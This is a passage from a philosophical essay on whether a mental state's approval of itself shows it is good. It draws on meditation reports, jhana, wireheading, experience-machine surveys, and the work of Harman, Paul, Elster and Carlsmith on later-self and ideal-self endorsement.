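Most depressed people don't endorse their condition either, but the illness can distort their judgement of it. Feelings of worthlessness are a symptom, and someone who has them may decide they deserve to feel bad. Loss of interest is another, and may leave a person not wanting anything to change, which from the outside looks like Frankfurt's satisfaction. In both cases the apparent approval is part of the depression, and we would expect it to disappear when the person recovers.

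### A calm that asks for nothing

In 2026, a meditator described reaching a calm far deeper than any they had known, halfway through a second ten-day retreat. Their back still hurt, but that felt all right. At one point, images of all their friends dying horribly came to mind, and they watched without distress. Nothing seemed to need changing. They had already felt bliss and joy by then, and thought this calm was unmistakably better.

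The meditator felt no urge to spread the calm and no loss when it ended. In the earlier notation, A(m) seems to have contained every state, so the calm was reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. The meditator approved of the calm, as Frankfurt's willing addict approves of his addiction, but unlike the addict, apparently would have done nothing to keep it.

Some people report that a state like this has become permanent. Jeffery Martin (2020) interviewed fifty such adults for 6 to 12 hours each. He called their condition persistent non-symbolic experience, mainly because it was the only name that nearly all of them would accept. Many would call it awakening or enlightenment. Steven Byrnes discusses the study in *Awakening / Enlightenment / PNSE*. Some participants said that they had no sense of making decisions and that life unfolded while they watched. But many of them were coping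 well with demanding lives, including a doctoral student, a young professor and a senior executive.

The study can't show how stable the condition is, because Martin chose people who said they had it, and anyone who had lost it would not have qualified. Participants had also moved between versions of the condition, and a move often overturned their beliefs about it. They were still very sure they were experiencing a deeper reality, and some insisted that participants who described the condition differently didn't really have it. Their self-reports were not always reliable. Some complained of a poor memory for their own lives but seemed to the interviewer to remember perfectly well. Byrnes has seen doubts about the paper's reliability and treats it as a collection of anecdotes, which seems right.

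Byrnes also has a theory of why such people are less anxious. Suppose a friend emails to say she has news about her health. Most people feel anxious, and noticing their anxiety makes them more anxious. He thinks this happens because people connect their awareness with a self that owns the body and its feelings. Someone who has lost this sense of self can notice the anxiety without adding to it, so it fades unless there is something else to worry about. This would break the same kind of loop that traps Suzuki's teacher. Byrnes has hardly meditated and offers the theory with low confidence.

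### Insight or loss of concern

People who reach such states through meditation tend to describe them as seeing things as they are. Byrnes partly agrees. He thinks the ordinary sense of an inner self whose choices have no further cause is mistaken, so people who lose it have a more accurate picture in that respect. But he rejects other things they report, such as an infinite, invisible source of life.

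Critics suspect that meditators have merely stopped minding what is wrong with the world. In an online discussion, one argued that meditation works just as well for a murderer, who could suffer less and go on killing. Another thought that nobody could honestly be at ease in a world that contains torture, so the calm must be a delusion. An experienced meditator replied that people can feel at peace while fully recognising how bad the world is and wanting to change it, because their well-being need not depend on the state of the world. He accepted the point about the murderer, since someone who is calm about everything may also be calm about their own anger and the harm it does to others. He thought this was probably why Buddhist traditions teach right speech and right action as well as meditation.

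They also disagreed about a man who had gone through an early stage of awakening and decided to sit still until some physical need moved him. He then did very little for several years and didn't feel particularly bad about it. The critic found this frightening and feared that meditation might take away the desire to become a better person. The experienced meditator pointed out that the man had eventually found new motives and was now very active. The meditator compared this to getting rid of his own constant anxiety, after which he didn't know what to do with his time because most of his habits had served to avoid the anxiety.

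The man recovered, so his inactivity wasn't a fixed point. But the critic's objection remains, because for several years he apparently didn't want to leave a state that his earlier self might have considered a waste. Some worry is also useful. Byrnes argues that anxiety forces people to pay attention to problems they would rather ignore, such as an illness that doesn't hurt yet. He suggests that Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his many victims would have been better off if he had been more anxious about getting caught.

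Nobody had actually died, so the meditator on the retreat didn't need to do anything about the images. Real news of a friend's death would have been a better test of whether they still cared. Their concern evidently survived the retreat, since they still wanted others to be free of suffering afterwards. But that project felt less "tight", and they couldn't tell whether going further would bring wisdom or confusion. We know much less about what happens to this concern in people who stay in such a state for years.

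### Bliss without compulsion

Jhana is a family of states of deep absorption that people enter during meditation and leave when they stop. Some of these states are intensely blissful, and some people report reaching them after a few months of practice. Jhana resembles wireheading in that the pleasure doesn't depend on anything going well outside the mind. If people simply sought the most pleasure, those who could enter jhana at will should hardly do anything else.

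Practitioners describe something different. One reported that jhana was far better than sex and available whenever he liked, yet he kept his job and his friends, and often forgot it was an option. Casual sex interested him less than before. In Berridge's terms, he seems to have liked jhana a great deal but wanted it very little, whereas Patient B-19 may have had the opposite pattern. His weak desire for jhana is also hard to explain with Byrnes's account of desire, in which the large, unexpected reward of the first jhana should make the meditator want it badly. Either the pleasure of jhana doesn't act on the brain as an ordinary reward does, or the reports leave something out.

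There are more ordinary explanations too. Entering jhana takes time and concentration, and people often neglect things they enjoy because starting takes effort. They might visit a town full of free pleasures less than once a week if it were an hour away. Reports may also be unrepresentative, since someone who meditated all day and lost their job might be less keen to recommend it. Olds could count how often a rat pressed the pedal, but for jhana we mostly have people's impressions of how often they return to it. Those impressions don't entirely agree. The meditator on the retreat said that bliss, unlike equanimity, makes one want more. It would be better evidence if practitioners kept a diary of when they could have entered jhana and whether they did.

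Many serious Buddhists value jhana only as a step towards enlightenment, and Buddhist cosmology includes a warning about staying in pleasant states. Its gods live long and delightful lives, but they have little reason to practise and fall to a lower realm once they have used up the merit that took them there. Some modern readers treat the realms as attractors in mind-space. On that reading, the god realm would be an attractor only for a time, because life there doesn't renew the conditions that produced it. A meditator could repeat the pattern by becoming so content that they stopped practising. If their skill then fell by 5 per cent a week, they would lose half of it in about three months and would have to practise again to get the bliss back.

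## Whether a state's approval of itself shows that it is good

A meditator can leave jhana and compare it with ordinary life, but many changes to the mind are hard to undo, so people have to decide about them in advance. Suppose a woman could have a permanent electrode implanted that would leave her delighted with her condition. Her current goals imply that this would waste her life, while the goals she would have afterward imply that it was the best decision she ever made. She would never hold both sets of goals at once, so she can't simply weigh one against the other, and someone has to decide which set to judge the implant by.

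Philosophers have given four main answers. We could side with her earlier self, who has to make the choice, or with her later self, who knows what the electrode is like. We could appeal to an idealised self, the person she would be after perfect reflection. Or we could say that her condition would be good or bad whatever any of these selves thought of it.

### The earlier self and the experience machine

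The argument for trusting the earlier self is that the change itself may produce the later approval. Gandhi refuses the pill that would make him a killer, even though he would be content afterwards. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, imagines a drug that would make her choose terribly and feel happy with every choice. She would be glad she had taken it, but that gives her no reason to take it.

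Most people also refuse Robert Nozick's experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which the machine gives people any experiences they like for the rest of their lives, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves them back. They won't remember plugging in, and everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody needs them to stay behind. Nozick thought people would refuse because they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

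*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) describes a survey in which 66 of 79 students (84 per cent) refused to connect to the machine. About a third of those who refused did not accept the terms of the story and gave reasons that Nozick had tried to rule out, such as that the machine might break down.

Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place inside a machine, and then asked whether they wanted to unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent chose reality when they were told nothing about their real life. The figure was 13 per cent when they were told they were really in a maximum security prison, and 50 per cent when they were told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they already have, whether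 or not it is real.

If attachment to one's present life were the whole explanation, about 84 per cent should have stayed in the machine when they knew nothing about the alternative, but only 46 per cent did. Suppose attachment adds the same number of points to whichever life a person already has. Then without attachment, 69 per cent would choose reality, and attachment would raise or lower that figure by 15 points. This estimate is very rough, because the two surveys asked different people different questions. De Brigard also had only 24 students for each version, so the margin of error on the 54 per cent who chose to leave is about 20 points. People may also have had a good reason to stay, unrelated to inertia, because unplugging might have meant losing everyone they knew, as Weijers (2018) points out in *Experience Machine Experiments*.

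Weijers tried to remove people's attachment to their present life from Nozick's thought experiment in stages. In his final version, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his best times were in the machine. About 55 per cent of students thought the machine would be better for Boris, compared with the 16 per cent who would enter Nozick's machine themselves. Removing distracting details from the story accounted for about 16 points of the rise, choosing for a stranger for 12, and splitting the stranger's past evenly between the machine and reality for another 12. Attachment to the present therefore explains about 30 per cent of the rise if only the even split removes it, and about 60 per cent if choosing for a stranger removes it too.

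Family and friends seem to matter a great deal. In a later online survey, 42 per cent of 140 people thought they should accept a place in a machine. Among another 101, who were told that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68 per cent thought so.

These results weaken both the earlier and the later self's claim to decide, because a verdict that depends on the person's current situation is weak evidence about either option.

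Ordinary moral improvement is a harder problem for the view that the earlier self should decide. Imagine a man who despises foreigners and correctly predicts that a year abroad would change his attitude. Judged by his present goals, the change would make him worse, but few people would advise him to stay at home. And if earlier selves always decided, a seven-year-old who finds romance disgusting could rule it out for life. Shemmer agrees with Derek Parfit, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, that the reasons people will have in future sometimes count now. That is why a 25-year-old who doesn't care about old age should probably still save for it.

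### Being glad afterwards

The later self has the advantage of experience. Harman describes trying to decide one evening whether to work on a paper or go to a movie. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and rightly took this as a sign that she should.

She suggests that such reasoning seems to rest on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if you reasonably expect that you will later reasonably prefer something, and that you won't be in a worse position to judge, then you should prefer it now. A similar principle for beliefs is attractive, because beliefs always aim at the truth and the truth stays the same. Harman argues that the principle for desires is false:

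1. A fourteen-year-old who has decided to have a baby can predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it.
2. This later preference will be reasonable, and she won't be misinformed.
3. But she should now prefer to wait until she is older.
4. So a preference that she will reasonably hold later can be one that she shouldn't hold now.

Coming to love someone changes what it is reasonable to prefer. A mother can admit that waiting to have a child would have been wiser and still not wish that her child had never existed. Before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so she can't rely on that preference when deciding whether to wait.

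Harman also uses the example of parents deciding whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant. She assumes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, and many Deaf people do not accept. But one good counterexample is enough to refute the principle, and the fourteen-year-old's case doesn't depend on that assumption.

The girl would be glad whichever choice she made, because if she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be just as thankful for that one. Harman gives a counterexample to the idea that the better choice is the one that would leave a person more glad. Mary has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would leave all of them considerably worse off, yet she would love the child so much that she could not bear the thought of its not existing. If she stops at four, she will feel only mildly satisfied at having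 been prudent.

| Choice | Glad afterwards if they go ahead? | Glad afterwards if they don't? |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the paper | Yes | Probably not |
| Having a baby at fourteen | Yes | Yes |
| Mary having a fifth child | Yes, intensely | Yes, mildly |

Gladness is a good sign in the first case because working on the paper really is better, and that is why Harman will be glad. She says gladness stops being a good reason in some circumstances, such as when it is unreasonable, comes from misleading evidence or from love for a particular person, or arises because people can't identify with who they would otherwise have been.

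The last of these covers many self-endorsing states. In one of Harman's examples, she doesn't mind being lazy and likes to challenge authority, but predicts that the Army Reserves would make her tough and respectful, and that she would come to value the change. She thinks this prediction gives her no reason to enlist. That seems right, but it gives people little guidance on the decisions that would change them most. Howard makes a similar complaint and proposes that people can still consider their later approval, provided that they compare what they would think in *every* relevant future.

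Howard is mainly concerned with what parents may do to their children. She repeats a supposedly true story about an old French circus clown whose father broke his legs when he was a child to make him walk comically. The clown blessed his father for this on television. The father could perhaps have predicted his son's gratitude, but he should also have considered the son he would have had if he had left the legs alone. That son would presumably have been horrified by the idea of having them broken.

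John Rawls described a psychiatrist whose treatment makes a patient give up one philosophical belief for another. Even if she later approves of the treatment and the new belief, Rawls thought this did nothing to justify it. Howard thinks Rawls rejected later approval too quickly, since all our values have causes, including the ones we learned at school. The weight of the patient's approval depends on whether she can now give reasons for it other than having had the treatment.

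This is a useful test, but people can usually find reasons for what they already believe. The old clown, for example, could no doubt defend the dignity of his profession at length.

### Vampires, sour grapes and ordinary learning

Sometimes people can't even imagine what their later self would be approving of. Paul (2014), in *The Transformative Experience*, imagines that you have one chance to become a modern vampire, who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already done it, and they tell you that it is wonderful but that they can't explain it to a human. In a piece for Oxford University Press, Paul calls an experience transformative if you can't know what it will be like for you until you undergo it, and if it changes your core preferences.

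Neither self is in a good position to judge. You don't know what being a vampire is like, and your friends, who do, now have the preferences of vampires. Paul concludes that you can't make the choice rationally by comparing what each life would be like for you. According to Bykvist (2015), in a review of *Transformative Experience*, Paul thinks you can still choose rationally if you value discovering what the new life is like, whether it turns out to be good or bad. Bykvist finds this surprising, since it seems you could rationally refuse for other reasons, such as an objection to drinking blood. Curiosity also seems a poor guide to permanent changes, because it would give you as much reason to accept the electrode as to become a parent.

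Jon Elster described a different way for approval to go wrong in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, because they adjust to what is available without the person noticing. A woman whose family never let her study may sincerely say that she has no interest in books. Elster distinguished this unnoticed adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend.

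Approval is therefore more convincing when other options are open. If the woman has a place at a university and still prefers to stay at home, a lack of choice can't explain her preference. Elster also noted that adaptive preferences tend to change back when the options do, while what people learn from experience usually lasts. Whether a preference lasts is less helpful for judging self-endorsing states, since addictions can last just as long.

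People can easily use the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss others. Harman mentions the view, which Elizabeth Barnes has criticised, that deaf people are glad to be deaf only because they can't escape it. Harman thinks their gladness is entirely reasonable and needs no such explanation. She denies only that it shows deafness is as good as hearing.

Later approval does seem to count as evidence when it follows ordinary learning. Suppose a man who dislikes opera takes a course on it. Some people finish such courses loving opera and others stay bored, so if he ends up loving it, that is some evidence that opera is worth loving. He can probably also explain what he used to miss, such as how the orchestra contradicts what a character is singing. If he had instead taken a drug that made people love whatever they heard, his love of opera would not be evidence of its worth, even if he loved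 it just as much.

Suppose a change is as likely to be good for someone as bad. If 80 per cent of people approve afterwards when the change was good for them and 20 per cent approve when it was bad, approval raises the chance that it was good from 50 to 80 per cent. But if everyone who benefits from becoming a vampire approves of it, and so do 95 per cent of those it harms, approval raises the chance only from 50 to 51 per cent. If becoming a vampire would make your friends enthusiastic whether or not it was good for them, their enthusiasm is almost no evidence that it was good, however sincere it is and however many of them share it.

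This calculation assumes that a change can be bad for someone who approves of it. On some views, a change is good simply because the right version of the person would approve of it.

### What an ideal self would endorse

On one popular view, something is good for a person if, and because, they would value it after ideal reflection. This means that the ideal self's attitudes make things good. On a different view, values exist independently of those attitudes, and an ideal self might just be good at detecting them.

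The view explains how people can be wrong about what is good for them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has treated it as roughly his best guess, gives several examples. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing, and he would stop caring about it in this way if he knew. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't want this. Their present desires don't seem to determine what is good for them, and an idealised version of each would want something else.

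Carlsmith objects that there are many ways to idealise a person, and they may give different answers. An ideal self with full information would need a mind far larger than any human's, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This giant self's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines. The machines compute something that the giant self can't explain to him, and that is probably not conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies. His giant self tells him that this would be a terrible mistake, and he would agree if he became that self. He doesn't know whether his giant self has seen something precious or gone mad.

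One response is to choose the procedure without consulting the person's attitudes, for example by giving everyone all the facts. But the facts don't determine how to settle a conflict between two things a person values for their own sake, and the order in which people learn them may matter. Suppose someone in the worked example starts with a confidence of 0.5 and reads two books, one that raises it by 0.1 and one that lowers it by 0.1, thinking for three rounds after each. If they read the favourable book first, they go from 0.6 to about 0.80, drop to 0.70 after the second book, and end at complete conviction. If they read the same books in the opposite order, they end at complete rejection.

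Another response is to let people's present attitudes decide how to idealise them. But many people are torn about how to reflect, just as they are torn about what to value. If someone isn't torn, their opinion about how to reflect becomes the one opinion that reflection can't correct. They might, for example, favour a procedure that takes their religious beliefs as given and never examines them.

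We could instead use the procedure that people would choose if they were ideal, but this is circular. Many different procedures would each produce people who would choose that same procedure. Carlsmith notes that if he can brainwash someone into caring only about paperclips, he can probably also make them regard the brainwashing as "seeing the light". This is the same problem that self-ratifying beliefs have, applied to values.

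Defenders may hope that all reasonable procedures end in similar equilibria. Most of the comparable pairs in Freivogel's simulations ended in different equilibria, which counts against this. But the simulations used only seven sentences, and real people have far more to reflect on.

Defenders can also accept some disagreement between procedures. Some people are clearly bald, although nobody can say exactly how much hair makes the difference. Similarly, hardly any plausible ideal version of Carlsmith wants to spend his life eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake even if those versions disagree about other things. This reply works badly for wireheading. Carlsmith imagines people who enter machines that induce bliss and regularly come out believing that nothing is better. If ideal reflection includes a visit to the machine, the ideal self may be a wirehead, but if it doesn't, the ideal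 self is rejecting something it has never felt.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay discussed a third reply, which is to bet that the procedures converge. A person gains by deferring to them if they converge, and seems to lose nothing if they don't, because then no answer is better than another. The reader objected that only people whose values are still unsettled have nothing to lose. Someone with firm convictions could give them up for the arbitrary result of one procedure among many.

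Carlsmith comes to treat his possible ideal selves as advisers. When a friend was upset that his own ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith replied that the friend would be free to reject that self. This seems sensible, but it gives up much of what the view was supposed to provide. If the woman with the electrode must decide which of her possible selves to listen to, the decision again rests with her earlier self, who now has better advice.

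### Goodness without approval

The remaining answer is that goodness doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, contrasts views on which our reasons to act come only from our desires with views on which they come from facts about value. A value-based view allows us to call an agent wrong for wanting to maximise suffering, even if its goals are consistent and it would keep them after any amount of reflection. This judgment is hard to justify on the other three answers, because every version of the agent agrees with its goals.

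The simplest view of this kind about a person's own good is hedonism, which holds that only pleasure is good for someone in itself. A hedonist can defend the wirehead's life quite well, because if it is intensely pleasant and lasts, the wirehead could never notice anything missing. People who recoil from it may be attached to the life they know, worried about the equipment or thinking of their duties to others, but none of these shows that the life would be bad for the person living it. Daily Philosophy's *Simulating Pleasure* adds that a machine could supply better friends, for example ones who are always on time.

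People also object less to artificial pleasure when it doesn't replace the world around them. In a study by Hindriks and Douven, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 per cent of people chose the experience machine, but 53 per cent chose a pill that improved how they felt without changing what they perceived. An electrode is more like the pill than the machine. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. That example helps the hedonist less, because the other people in Second Life are real.

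Rowland (2017) argues in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the surveys don't support hedonism, because someone may think that reality matters but that a large amount of pleasure matters more. Suppose being real adds 2 points to Boris's life and each point of pleasure adds 1. If he would have 9 points of pleasure in the machine and 6 in reality, the machine is better by 9 to 8. If he would have 6 in both, reality is better by 8 to 6. When Rowland gave 81 people a version in which both lives would be equally happy, 73 chose reality for Boris.

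Hedonists reply that even someone who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should choose reality if they lose no pleasure by doing so, in case they are wrong. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call this the "freebie problem". But people don't seem to have been thinking this way. When Rowland asked them to explain their choice, most of those who chose reality said that it matters in itself, and only one said that it made no difference. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest instead that when people compare a real life with an equally pleasant simulated one, they notice that the real one does more for others, and mistake this for a benefit to the person living it. This is harder to rule out, because people may not have managed to ignore the effects on others, even though Rowland told them to.

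The hedonist's defence of the wirehead's life relies on pleasure, not on the wirehead's approval. If the electrode produces wanting without liking, as Kent Berridge suspects it did for Patient B-19, a hedonist should think the life is bad even if the person insists on continuing. A hedonist should also think the life is good if the electrode does produce great pleasure, even if the person is ashamed of it.

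One problem for views that separate goodness from approval is the case of a woman who has friends, knowledge and an important career, but feels nothing about any of them. She has reflected on her life for years, knows everything relevant about it, and would still feel nothing after ideal reflection. A theory may count her life as excellent, but it is hard to see how it is good *for her*. Hedonists avoid this problem because her life contains no pleasure, but they then have to accept that the wirehead's life is good. We also still have to find out what is good, and we can only do that by examining our judgements, so we still need to know when to trust the result.

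### Tests for an endpoint

One possible test requires the person to approve of each change just before it happens. This rules out a permanent electrode for most people, because they would refuse it, and it also protects Rawls's patient. The test is less useful against gradual change, since losing 1 per cent of what one cares about at each step adds up. It also blocks some improvements, including the year abroad for the man who despises foreigners.

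We could make the test stricter by having someone check the person's approval. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years and never take a step that another ten copies would reject after thinking about it for as long. But he sees no reason to stop at ten copies, or at one layer of checking. The copies also share his starting values, so they may share his mistakes. Showing the endpoint to the original person is simpler and catches gradual drift, provided they can understand it. Carlsmith could understand a world of puppies, but not the world his giant self prefers.

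Another test is whether approval survives new evidence, but passing it is informative only if the evidence could have changed the person's mind. A wirehead stays content whatever the news, because news has no effect on the reward signal. It also matters who selects the evidence. In one of Harman's examples, she knows that an expedition would supply her with misleading signs of an important discovery. Everything she found would suggest that the trip was worthwhile, even though it wasn't.

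Carlsmith also considers distrusting any method of persuasion that would have worked whatever its message. This test gives us reason to distrust hypnotic speakers, but it also counts against loving one's home town, since most people would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. And it misses some troubling cases. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists who are glad they read it. The novel passes the test because its effect depends on its content. An altruist who refuses to read it is avoiding either evidence or brainwashing, and we can't use this test to determine which.

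The third test is whether people reach the same endpoint from many starting points. Such convergence alone shows only that the endpoint has a large basin of attraction. In the earlier example of a contracting mind, everyone's confidence ends near 0.7, even if the evidence supports 0.3. The electrode might attract people of every temperament and moral outlook for reasons unrelated to whether it is good for them. Carlsmith worries that some idea could likewise take over every version of him that learned enough to encounter it.

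Agreement is better evidence when people reach it by different routes, each of which could have led elsewhere. Opponents of slavery, for example, included Quakers who argued from scripture, philosophers who argued from natural rights, and formerly enslaved people who described what slavery was like. These groups read one another's work, so their conclusions weren't fully independent, but the groups had much less in common than a thousand people with the same electrode. Many slaveholders would have failed the test of approving each step in advance, since abolition was a disaster by their own goals.
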